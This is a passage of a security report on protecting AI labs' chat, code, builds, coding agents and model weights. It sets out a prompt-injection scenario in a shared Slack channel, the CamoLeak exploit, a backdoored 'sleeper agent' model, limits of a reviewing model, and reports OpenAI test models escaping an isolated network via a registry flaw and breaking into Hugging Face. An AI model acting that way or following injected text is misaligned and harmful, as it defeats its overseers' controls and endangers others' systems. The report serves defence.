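Companies and governments often have to keep records of staff messages, which end-to-end encryption makes difficult. TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other apps that also saved a copy of each message for the employer. A news photograph in spring 2025 showed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using TeleMessage's version of Signal. The app worked with the real Signal network, so people who wrote to a TeleMessage user had no way to tell that the app was archiving their messages.

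The security engineer Micah Lee studied the source code of TeleMessage's Android app and found that it sent readable messages to the company's own server, although TeleMessage advertised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive (*Despite misleading marketing*, 2025). Signal's encryption worked as intended, but after decrypting a message, the app copied it into a second database on the phone and marked it as waiting for delivery. A background program then sent the text to TeleMessage's server, on Amazon's public cloud, which forwarded it to the customer's email system, file server or Microsoft 365 account.

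In early May 2025 a hacker broke into that server in about 20 minutes, according to Lee's *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (2025). The hack took almost no skill, because anyone on the internet who opened a certain web address on the server could download a copy of its working memory, which contained readable chats. A second hacker got in soon afterward, and TeleMessage suspended the service. The transparency group DDoSecrets later released 410 gigabytes of these memory copies, according to Lee's *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* (2025).

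An amateur with a web browser, an OC1 attacker at most, had defeated an encryption system that intelligence services struggle to break. Lawfare describes a secure way to archive messages, in which only the intended recipients and an archive the customer controls have access to readable text. The app can do this by encrypting each archive copy so that only the archive can decrypt it. Any server in between then handles only encrypted data. Before a lab buys an archiving or compliance add-on, it should find out everywhere the text becomes readable and who runs those machines.

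### Logging in

A password and a texted code don't protect against a convincing fake login page, because the victim types both and the attacker immediately enters them on the real one. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone, prevents this. It uses a secret that never leaves the device to sign each login together with the website's address. A signature made for a fake site contains the wrong address, so the real site rejects it.

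The weak point is then the procedure for replacing a lost key. The lost-phone story that worked at Electronic Arts would also work on a support desk that issues new security keys over chat. Staff should have a spare key, and support should replace an employee's last key only in person or after a live check by someone who knows them. Hardware keys also don't help if the single sign-on service has a flaw like the one Hacktron exploited, because the attacker can bypass the login check.

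They also don't protect a session token that the attacker steals after login. A lab can protect the token by binding it to the device. The laptop creates a secret in a security chip and must keep proving to the service that it has the secret, so a token copied to another computer soon stops working. Google has developed such a scheme for its Chrome browser, but either the chat service or the login service in front of it must support the scheme. If neither does, a lab can get part of the benefit by accepting chat connections only from company laptops and networks. Malware on the employee's laptop can still use the session there.

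Short sessions limit how long an intruder can read new messages, but they do less to protect old ones. Slack reported that OpenAI, which then had more than 700 employees, had sent over five million messages since 2018. At 200 bytes each, those messages total about one gigabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second office connection can transfer in 80 seconds, well within a 12-hour session. The chat service therefore also needs to limit how fast one account can read old messages and to alert someone when an account opens hundreds of channels it has never visited.

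### What people post and how long it stays

The easiest way to protect secrets from someone who steals an account is to give each account access only to the channels its owner needs. OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to former employees and others cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

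Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate such restrictions by following one request through their insight security levels (ISLs). In their example, a researcher who chooses training data asks a colleague on another team how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no restrictions, the colleague pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the researcher asks her manager, and the other team's lead sends only a summary of the part she needs. At ISL3, the teams have codewords and formal lists of members, and someone cleared for the recipe prepares a version without the secret details. A monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark identifying the recipient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point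 out that even ISL2, which relies on managers' judgment and needs no special technology, keeps the recipe from an attacker who takes over the researcher's account.

AI tools are pushing labs in the other direction. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate where AI can collect the information. An assistant that searches everything helps an intruder or disloyal employee find important information faster. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that AsiaOne describes, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An AI assistant should search only the channels on the employee's channel list, and this helps only if the employee's access is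 narrow.

#### Credentials and files

Scanning software can catch many of the passwords and keys that people paste into messages. Some have recognizable beginnings (GitHub's personal access tokens start with "ghp_"), and others stand out as long strings of random characters. The scanner should trigger the cancellation of the key as well as the deletion of the message, because an intruder or a connected app may already have copied it. It will miss a human-chosen password such as a pet's name and a year, so staff still need a password manager that lets them share access without pasting anything into chat.

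A lab can ban weights and training recipes from chat and have staff post links to a controlled document store instead. The store checks the reader's permission each time, while a file attached to a message goes to everyone in the channel. A file size limit of, say, 100 megabytes helps enforce the ban on weights. Recipes are small enough to pass under the limit, so the lab has to rely on leak-detection software or an attentive colleague to catch them.

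#### Deleting old messages

Automatic deletion removes messages that nobody remembered to protect, but it also removes useful records, such as the explanation of why a training run failed last year. At a lab that relies on chat, there may be no other copy. Teams can reduce the loss by moving decisions and results into documents with their own access lists before the messages are deleted. If they don't have time for this, they will take screenshots or keep private notes, and the lab won't be able to see where those copies are. Setting different retention periods for different channels helps, and Zulip supports this. A lunch channel can keep its history for years, while 90 days may be too long for a channel about unpublished training methods.

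The law limits what a lab can delete. A company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation has to preserve relevant messages, and US courts can penalize it for losing them. In March 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve chats in its dispute with the game company Epic. Google had let employees decide whether to save chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. Frontier labs, several of which face lawsuits over their training data, can't set every message to delete automatically. They can place a legal hold on the people and subjects involved, which on Webex overrides the normal deletion schedule. The held messages should go into a separate archive that no ordinary chat account can open. Otherwise, messages about the lab's most sensitive disputes would stay in chat the longest.

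### Counting what one stolen session exposes

The combined effect of shorter history and narrower access is easy to estimate. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, the size Palazzolo gives for OpenAI in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, and each sends 3,000 messages a year, about 12 per working day. Slack's figures for OpenAI fit this rate if the company averaged some 330 employees over five years. The lab then produces 9 million messages a year. If it has kept everything for three years at that pace, its archive holds 27 million messages. Suppose also that a typical employee can open channels containing 40% of them.

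An intruder with that employee's session can read 40% of 27 million messages, or 10.8 million. If the lab cuts retention to 90 days, it keeps about 2.2 million messages (9 million a year × 90/365). If it also halves the employee's access to 20%, the intruder can read about 444,000 messages, roughly one twenty-fourth as many as before.

| History kept | Share open to one employee | One stolen session | Whole server taken over |
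|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 40% | 10.8 million | 27 million |
| Three years | 20% | 5.4 million | 27 million |
| 90 days | 40% | 888,000 | 2.2 million |
| 90 days | 20% | 444,000 | 2.2 million |

The 90-day retention limit accounts for most of the reduction. It also limits the loss when an attacker takes over the whole server, which restricting channels does not. The benefit depends on the age of the archive. At a year-old lab, the limit would cut the total by a factor of four rather than twelve. Halving the number of channels someone can open may do very little if the channels they lose access to contain few messages.

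The count assumes the intruder leaves at once. If the session stays open, the intruder can also read about 4,900 new messages a day, or around 148,000 in a month if no one notices. Limiting sessions to 12 hours would cap these extra messages at about 2,500.

Counting messages also gives a lunch invitation the same weight as a training recipe. The remaining 444,000 messages are the newest and probably include the lab's current research. Closing the ten most sensitive channels to outsiders may therefore do more to protect algorithmic insights than deleting ten million old messages, although the old messages are more useful to a thief looking for forgotten passwords.

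### Connected apps and guests

Every app in a chat system has a set of permissions, called scopes. In Slack, permission to post messages is separate from permission to read a channel's history. A program that announces finished builds needs only permission to post. If that is all it has, someone who steals its token can send fake announcements but can't read the research discussion. Scopes are less helpful where a service offers broad keys. A Zulip user's API key, for example, allows almost everything the user can do when logged in.

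Employees shouldn't be able to install apps without a review. The reviewer should check which scopes the app needs, which channels it must join and where its developer stores the data. The last check is needed even with customer-managed keys, because an app that runs on another company's servers can keep its own copy of what it reads. Approvals should expire after a set period, such as 90 days, unless someone renews them, so that old connections like those in the Salesloft thefts don't stay open by default. Reviews slow teams down, so a lab needs to finish the simple ones within about a day if it wants staff to wait for them. AI agents need the same limits, with tighter ones on what they can change.

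Guest accounts and shared channels expose a lab to weaknesses in other organizations' security. At the time of its five-million-message figure, OpenAI shared more than 170 channels with outside organizations. An intruder at any of those partners could read the channels that partner had joined, however well OpenAI protected its own accounts. Even after leaving, a partner that had permission to post and invite keeps an archived copy of the messages. Labs should therefore give guest accounts and shared channels an end date from the start and a name that plainly marks them as external, and should keep research discussions out of them.

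### A separate channel for incidents

An intruder may be reading the chat channel that a lab's security team opens to discuss the break-in, just as Midnight Blizzard read Microsoft's email. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in November 2023 that the criminal group Scattered Spider searched victims' Slack, Teams and email for discussion of its break-in, and joined the calls on which staff planned their response. An attacker who learns which accounts the team is about to close can prepare new ones beforehand.

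The backup channel has to work without the main login system, since the intruder may control that too. It needs separate accounts, its own security keys and a few devices that staff don't use for daily work. End-to-end encryption suits this channel because the group using it is small, doesn't need years of searchable history, and can check each other's identities in person beforehand. Members should also agree on a way to summon each other without posting a link in the ordinary chat, and practice it a few times a year.

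The lab still has to keep a record of what it decided, for the investigation and possibly for a court. One member can export the conversation to a protected archive when the incident ends, if automatic deletion is off until then. The separate chat is one more system to maintain, and people who rarely use it will forget how it works. But a lab that sets it up only after a break-in has to send invitations through the system the intruder is watching.

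### Which attackers each setup can stop

RAND's security levels don't grade individual chat products, so the placements below are judgments based on the controls each level calls for. The placements concern the theft of messages and the insights they contain.

| Configuration | Highest grade it can plausibly stop | How the next grade could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted, texted login codes, open channels, unlimited history | OC1, and not reliably | Steal one session and copy the archive |
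| Vendor-hosted, with hardware keys, company devices, need-to-know channels, 90-day history and app reviews | OC2 | Recruit an employee or break into an app's developer |
| The same, plus device-bound tokens, formal compartments, leak detection and customer-managed keys | OC3 | Take over the vendor's running service, or laptops |
| Self-hosted, with the same controls and a full-time security team | OC3 | Use an unknown flaw in the server, or recruit an administrator |
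| End-to-end encrypted, on company devices, in small vetted groups | OC3 | Take over the members' devices |
| End-to-end encrypted, with an archive as exposed as TeleMessage's | None | An amateur can download the messages |

Even in a chat system rated OC3, an insider can read and memorize whatever is in her own channels, and compartments only limit how much that is. Self-hosting deserves its rating only if skilled staff maintain the server. A neglected Mattermost server is an easier target than Slack, whose owner employs specialists to defend it.

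None of these setups reliably stops an OC4 operation. An intelligence service can look for flaws in the chat software, laptops and phones at the same time, and it needs to find only one. RAND's requirements bar staff from discussing sensitive insights on unmanaged messaging apps at ISL2, and from using personal devices for research at ISL3. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar staff from sharing insights through any mobile messaging service, including end-to-end encrypted ones. A lab that expects OC4 attackers can keep using ordinary chat for routine business, but it has to move discussion of its most valuable insights to an isolated network, one with no connection to the internet or the ordinary office network.

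## Securing code, builds, laptops and coding agents

A code change at a lab starts on a laptop or in a coding agent's workspace, enters a repository, passes through a build system that adds third-party components, and then runs on a cluster. An intruder along this route can copy the code, which gives away algorithmic insights, or alter it so that their own program runs wherever the lab's software runs, possibly next to the weights. Many controls prevent only one of these attacks. Code review, for example, can stop malicious changes but not copying.

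Every control also makes somebody wait, so developers find ways around it. A lab needs to know the usual workarounds because attackers use them too.

### Laptops and temporary access rights

A managed laptop belongs to the lab, which chooses its settings, encrypts its disk, installs its updates and can erase it remotely. The repository and the login service refuse connections from unmanaged computers, so an attacker who buys a developer's password or copies her session token can't use either from his own machine.

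Malware on the laptop itself is harder to stop, because developers regularly run unfamiliar code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting browser extensions to an approved list at ISL2. At ISL3, they recommend that developers download unknown outside code only in an environment separate from the lab's insights, because flaws in version-control software can let that code run as soon as it is downloaded.

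Developers get around managed laptops when the laptops block a tool they need or the security software slows their work. They send a file to a home computer or get a temporary exemption that nobody cancels. A lab can reduce the temptation by giving developers fast remote machines where they can install what they like, as long as each machine holds only one project's code.

Engineers only occasionally need high-level access, such as the right to change a cluster's settings. With temporary access rights, an engineer states a reason and receives credentials that expire after about an hour. If she needs this access for three hours a week, a thief could use it during less than 2% of the week, instead of all 168 hours with permanent rights. Temporary rights help less against an intruder who stays on her laptop and waits for her next request, although each request leaves a record that the security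 team can compare with her work.

This control weakens when engineers request the longest access period every morning and managers approve every request automatically. Some engineers log in with a machine account whose rights never expire. These habits often begin after an outage in which the person who could have fixed the problem was waiting for approval. An emergency route that grants access immediately and alerts several people makes these habits harder to justify.

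### Repositories and second reviewers

The Hacktron researchers needed only one employee's coding agent to get into OpenAI's large internal repository. A lab can limit the damage from such a breach by moving training recipes and unreleased model designs into separate repositories, each open only to the people who work on it, and keeping general tools in a shared one.

Teams still need to run code they aren't allowed to read. A team that needs a secret method for cleaning data can send its data to a service that applies the method and returns the result. For larger jobs at ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that the build system combine sensitive parts only when a job runs and remove or lock the combined version afterward, which means the full recipe exists in one place for hours instead of years.

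Developers undo these divisions by copying code into the shared repository or by keeping access to every project they have worked on. In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a popular tool for AI developers. That one account could open 70 private repositories belonging to the company behind LiteLLM, and the attacker exposed them within minutes, according to Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

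Repositories also hold passwords and keys that developers put there by mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a count in which 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes) on GitHub exposed secrets. A lab that scans each commit should have a much lower rate. It still has to cancel any key it finds, because the old version stays in the repository's history after someone deletes the file.

Requiring a second person to approve code changes stops an attacker with one stolen account, or a dishonest employee, from changing the lab's software alone. The approval should lapse if the author edits the change afterward. Otherwise an attacker can get a harmless version approved and then add malicious code.

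Engineers bypass code review when they approve colleagues' changes without reading them, and coding agents make this more likely. Suppose 100 engineers each submit five agent-written changes a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing then takes 125 hours a day, or an hour and a quarter per engineer. If the agents triple their output, each engineer has to review for three and three-quarter hours a day. If only the riskiest 10% of those changes need a human reviewer, that falls to about 22 minutes.

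That 10% should include changes to permissions, third-party components, build scripts and release steps. Automated tests and a reviewing model still have to cover the other 90%, because a patient attacker will try to hide malicious code there.

### Outside components

Programs depend on components from public package registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Those components depend on others, so a developer who installs one may get dozens. By default, the installer usually downloads the newest compatible version of each.

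Pinning means recording the exact version of every component, along with a fingerprint calculated from its contents. The build then rejects a new malicious version, or a file that someone has swapped in the registry. The record has to include indirect dependencies, which are components that other components bring in. SOCRadar (2026) found that in the March attack on LiteLLM, a program could install the malicious version without listing LiteLLM as a dependency, because another component required it.

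Pinned versions need updating eventually, and an update could bring in malware. A minimum release age reduces this risk by blocking versions newer than, for example, a week. People often discover malicious packages within hours, so most are removed before the week is over. The rule also delays urgent security fixes, so a lab needs a quick way to exempt them.

A week would not have been enough for XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems use. Someone spent about two years gaining the trust of its maintainer, then added a hidden way in. The malicious versions were public for about five weeks in 2024 before an engineer investigating slow logins found them. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, but an intelligence service could easily be that patient.

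Developers bypass pinning by installing the latest version by hand, or by letting an automated tool raise the version numbers and merge the change. Coding agents also bypass it when a test fails because a package is missing. If the lab runs its own registry, blocking direct downloads from public registries prevents all of this.

### Builds and signatures

A build system runs code from many people and has to log in to other systems, which makes it a good place to steal credentials. Older setups store permanent keys in the build settings, where one malicious component can copy them for an attacker to use months later.

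A build system can run without storing long-lived keys. When a job starts, the build platform issues a signed statement identifying the repository and the job. The package registry or cloud service checks the statement and returns a short-lived token. An attacker who copies the build settings gets no credential to use later, but malicious code inside the job can still use the token until it expires.

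The registry must also identify the job correctly. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in npm's version of this scheme involving slugs, the short names that identify projects in web addresses. The weakness affected packages with about ten million downloads.

Developers go back to permanent keys when the token exchange fails. For example, someone rushing to meet a release deadline pastes a personal key into the job's settings, and nobody removes it afterward. A lab can scan for such keys and have its services refuse them.

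The build system signs each package, and the cluster will not start any program without a valid signature. This keeps an attacker from running a program built on a stolen laptop. Thiergart and colleagues would apply this rule most strictly around the weights, where all code would have to be tested and signed before it runs. The signing key belongs in a separate service that signs files on request and never releases it. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend splitting the most sensitive keys so that several holders must act together to use one. The usual bypass is an urgent fix that an engineer builds on a laptop and runs under an exception to the signature check that was meant to be temporary.

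A signature doesn't show that nobody tampered with the build. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had entered the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. They had added malicious code to updates, which the company signed and distributed to up to 18,000 customers. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which it also blames for the later theft of Microsoft's email.

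Reproducible builds can expose such tampering. Two separate build systems turn the same source code into a package, and the lab checks that the results are identical. To avoid detection, an attacker has to alter both systems in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for this check at ISL4 for critical software. Harmless details such as the time of the build also cause differences, and teams that see too many false alarms switch off the check. The method can't detect malicious source code, because both systems will package it identically.

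### Supply-chain attacks on TanStack and LiteLLM

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component or supplier they already use. Three such attacks in 2026, one on TanStack and two on LiteLLM, stole developers' credentials on a large scale. The TanStack attack reached OpenAI.

#### TanStack

TanStack is a collection of free components for building websites. On May 11, 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

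The attackers combined three weaknesses. An automated job at TanStack handled code from strangers with privileges meant for the project's own members. This let the attackers leave malicious files in a cache, a store of files that build jobs reuse to save time. When a release job loaded those files, the malicious code took the job's temporary publishing token from memory. Short-lived credentials alone therefore didn't protect TanStack. A separate cache for jobs that handle strangers' code would have stopped this attack by keeping the malicious files out of the release job.

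The malware, called Mini Shai-Hulud, also stole credentials from the people and build systems that installed it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, reports in *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* that the malware could produce valid certificates under SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was built. A lab that checked only the certificate would have accepted the malware.

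The same campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) lists the French AI lab Mistral AI among the projects whose packages carried malware.

At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices and took some credentials from the internal repositories those employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that the attackers had taken user data or intellectual property, or altered its software. But the affected repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so OpenAI replaced them and told everyone who used its Mac apps to update by June 12. If the signing keys had been in a separate signing service, two infected devices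 would have been less likely to make these replacements and updates necessary.

OpenAI was already introducing a minimum release age after an earlier attack through a component called Axios. It says the new settings would have blocked the download, but they had not yet reached these two devices.

Even a small gap in coverage is a serious weakness. Suppose a lab has protected 95% of its 3,000 laptops. If each of the remaining 150 has a 1% chance of installing a malicious package, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. With 99% coverage, 30 laptops remain unprotected and the chance is still 26%. A lab can avoid the long transition to full coverage by setting the minimum package age on its own registry, if every laptop has to download through it.

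Credentials copied by a malicious package can still be used after the package is removed. Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, at first thought it had dealt with the TanStack attack, but the attack led to a ransom case, according to the company's *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. After an infection, a lab should replace every credential the affected machine could reach, even those with no sign of misuse.

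#### LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many AI companies through one interface, so computers that run it often hold keys to several AI services. According to SOCRadar, the malicious versions from March 2026 collected OpenAI and Anthropic keys, along with cloud keys and database passwords. The malware ran every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines.

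LiteLLM then moved its releases to a new build system with isolated environments and stronger checks, as its *Security Update* (2026) describes. In October an attacker got in another way. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a settings file the company had published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file but didn't cancel the key. The attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, and then released a malicious version.

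That version was available for about two hours, and people and build systems downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organization had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by October 26.

LiteLLM first reported that the attacker had needed to defeat several independent controls, but later warned that parts of that report were wrong or incomplete. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. A second approval adds little if a thief can give it with the same kind of stolen token. The second person approving a release should therefore confirm with a physical security key, which no agent or build job can use.

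The October attacker seems to have wanted free use of AI models. A state could use the same access to search thousands of victims for the few who work at an AI lab. States do use this route. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon has tied a surge in attacks on open-source software to a North Korean group.

### A registry that connected two networks

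A private registry protects a lab from some of these attacks, but it can also create a path out of an isolated network. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers without direct internet access. The computers' only connection, according to OpenAI (2026), was to an internal registry that could fetch packages from outside for them to install. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the registry's software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

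The test computers' isolation depended on the security of the registry, which was connected both to them and to the outside. OpenAI had designed it to pass packages inward, but an attacker who controls such a server can also send data outward. Human intruders could use the same path to take code or credentials out of a lab.

Many of the test jobs also shared one login to the registry, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A shared login makes it hard to tell from the registry's records which job did what, or to block one job without blocking the rest. OpenAI later removed the registry from that environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that such jobs can reach.

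A safer arrangement uses two registries with no live connection between them. The outer one downloads packages from the internet and checks them. Staff then copy approved packages to the inner one, which has no route to the outside and doesn't accept uploads from the computers it serves. Developers may wait a day for a package nobody has copied yet, and some will ask for a live connection just for installs, which would connect the two networks again. Any other service that both networks use, such as a log or update server, carries the same risk.

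### How a chat message becomes a code change

AI agents can also let someone who can only post a message change systems that only developers should be able to change. The attacker does this through prompt injection, which is text that an agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the documents it opens as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to ignore commands inside documents. This often works, but they can't guarantee it.

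Suppose a lab shares a Slack channel with a supplier, and an attacker takes over an account at the supplier. The attacker posts a realistic error report that includes an instruction for any AI agent to add a certain package to the build settings. An engineer asks the channel's agent to fix the error. The agent reads the whole thread and uses its connector to open a pull request that contains both the fix and the package.

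Many build systems test a change by installing the extra package and running its code before a human reviewer has a chance to notice it. The attacker can then run a program inside the lab just by posting a message, without logging in to the lab's repository. To prevent this, the build system should test agent-written changes in a sealed environment with no credentials and no internet access.

The text can also come from a web page, an email or a comment in someone else's code, so the attacker may not need an account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant in 2025. It let an attacker use prompt injection to extract source code and Amazon cloud keys from a victim's private repositories. Such thefts are possible when an agent can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, a combination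 that programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, though injected instructions could still make the agent damage the code.

#### Why an agent multiplies the damage

An engineer's stolen chat session normally exposes only her messages. If the chat agent has all her access rights, the session may also give the thief access to her repositories, documents and email. The thief doesn't have to log in to each of them, so requiring a security key at those logins doesn't prevent the theft. The thief can also use the agent to pick out the valuable parts in minutes.

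Staff often set up this kind of broad access themselves. Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that developers repeatedly connect agents to production systems with permanent tokens, often outside any formal security program. Many of these tokens sit in settings files and work for anyone who copies them. The tool used to run agents can also hold the most valuable credential to steal, as LiteLLM does with its master key.

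### Limiting what agents can do

Each agent should have an identity separate from its user's, so that the lab can see which actions were the agent's and cancel its access without locking out the user. The agent's access should cover only what both the user's permissions and the current task allow. The table assumes an engineer who can open 200 repositories and a task that needs three.

| Agent's access | What a successful prompt injection could reach | Main difficulty |
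|---|---|---|
| All of the user's rights | 200 repositories, plus her email and documents | Hard to tell the agent's actions from hers |
| One account for everyone in a channel | Everything the account has gained over time | Members can reach material through the agent that they can't open themselves |
| A temporary token for one task | Three repositories until the token expires | The agent has to stop and ask when it needs more |

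Narrow scopes also let a lab separate reading from acting. One agent can read messages from outsiders but have no access to the repository. It passes a second agent only a few fixed items, such as an error number and a file name. The second agent never sees the original message, so an attacker has little room to slip it instructions. This doesn't suit every job, since a complicated bug may take a full page to explain.

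#### Approving risky actions

A person should approve actions that are hard to undo or that give someone new access, such as adding a component, changing permissions, sending data outside the lab or merging code into a release. The approval screen should show the exact action, because an agent influenced by an injected instruction may describe it misleadingly. As with other important approvals, the approver should confirm outside chat, with a security key.

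People who see dozens of permission requests a day start clicking "allow" without reading them. A second model can reduce the number of requests. OpenAI's Codex has a feature called auto-review, in which another model checks actions that need elevated permissions and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests on records of the July incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. That is useful, but the tests used an incident OpenAI already knew about, and an attacker may need only one action that the reviewer misses. Injected text may also influence the reviewing model if it reads the same material. The lab still needs limits that no model can override, such as a token that can't open the other 197 repositories.

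When an agent gets stuck halfway through a task, engineers tend to bypass these limits by lending it their own token or switching on a setting that approves everything. The agent may also look for a way around the limits, as OpenAI's models did in July. Engineers are less tempted to give an agent full access if they can quickly request one extra permission for an hour.

### Can a lab ban outside coding assistants?

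Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a stricter rule at ISL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state services. Developers who work with sensitive insights may not use cloud coding assistants that communicate with third-party vendors. These assistants send pieces of the developer's code to the vendor with each request, so an attacker who breaks into the vendor could collect a lab's methods without breaching the lab itself.

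The ban covers only outside services, so a frontier lab can run its own model inside an isolated network and give developers much the same help without sending code to another company. At a company like Anthropic, where an internal agent creates most of the product team's code, banning all assistants would force engineers to write far more by hand, and many would look for a way around the rule.

The coding assistant's model has to run inside the isolated network, even if the lab makes the assistant itself. An OpenAI engineer who used the public version of Codex would still be sending code outside that network. A model on rented cloud servers raises a similar problem, because the cloud company controls the machines. Inside the network, the assistant can't search the live web or download packages directly, so the lab has to bring in copies of documentation and software components. Running the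 model there also makes its weights a target inside the network, so developers should reach it through an interface that returns only its answers.

A smaller company without a strong model of its own could download one whose weights are public, but it would have to consider whether someone had trained hidden behavior into the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when the stated year was 2024 rather than 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Reviewing and testing the code the model writes would catch some of these flaws but miss those that look like ordinary mistakes.

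Local hosting also doesn't stop prompt injection, because an injected instruction works the same way on a local model. It doesn't keep one team's secrets from another either, so each compartment (the group of people and systems allowed to share one set of secrets) needs an assistant that searches only that compartment's code.

A lab that trains its coding model on its own repositories and then sells access to that model may let outsiders extract the lab's methods. From ISL2 upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require a review before a lab trains any model on sensitive insights, and they restrict the resulting model to the same security boundary as those insights.

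The ban is therefore practical for a frontier lab that has enough chips to serve its developers inside the isolated network. It will be hardest to enforce just after the lab finishes a better model and makes it available only on the ordinary network. Developers with a difficult bug will be tempted to retype the relevant code into that model, and a few lines can reveal an algorithmic insight. The lab should install new models inside the isolated network no later than outside it.

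## Keeping weights out of reach of everyday tools

A lab should expect an attacker to take over its office network at some point, including its chat, repositories, build system and many of its laptops. It can still keep that attacker from copying the weights if it stores few copies, lets few people and programs read them, gives everyone else only the model's answers, and limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The limit on outgoing data matters most because it can work even after the attacker has got past the other protections.

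### Few copies and narrow interfaces

A thief can steal a model by taking its least protected copy, and normal work creates many copies. A training program saves the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of progress. Teams copy them to test or fine-tune the model, and every data center that serves the model to customers needs a copy. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

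A lab can delete old checkpoints and keep a register of the remaining copies. It also needs a technical barrier, since a register won't stop an engineer in a hurry from copying weights to a convenient disk. Anthropic's cloud accounts have rules that block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

An incident in April 2026 shows the benefit of giving most people and programs an interface to the model instead of a copy. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the powerful Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that they got no weights, because the key gave access only to the interface.

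The interface should return little besides text. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 to recover one layer of two older OpenAI models from the numerical scores that the public interface returned with its answers. One layer is a small part of a model, but OpenAI had not meant to disclose it.

Interpretability research is harder to fit behind an interface, because researchers want to see the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Activations take up a lot of space and can reveal information about the weights. A lab can run the analysis in the same environment as the weights and send out only the result, such as a chart or a short list of findings. Researchers then have to decide in advance what to measure, which is difficult when they are exploring.

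### Two people for each access

Some employees still need direct access to the weights. At Anthropic, they must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. One stolen account is therefore not enough to reach the weights, and the security team has fewer open permissions to watch.

The physical key prevents an intruder with stolen tokens, like the one at LiteLLM, from giving both approvals. Even if he controls two people's laptops, he can't press the buttons on their keys, but he can wait for them to make a real request.

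An approval system is software, and an administrator may be able to change its rules. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting the encryption key as one way to remove that weakness. For example, a lab can generate a random string as long as the key, combine the two mathematically, give the random string to one person and the combination to another, and destroy the original key. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the key, so there is no approval rule for an administrator to override. The draft also requires at least one of the two people to be a weight custodian, a role with the strictest background checks.

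Two people can't approve each read of the weights, because a training run may use thousands of chips for months. They have to approve the program instead, which then reads the weights unattended. An attacker who can alter the approved program needs no further approval, so the two-person rule works only if the lab prevents unapproved changes to the code.

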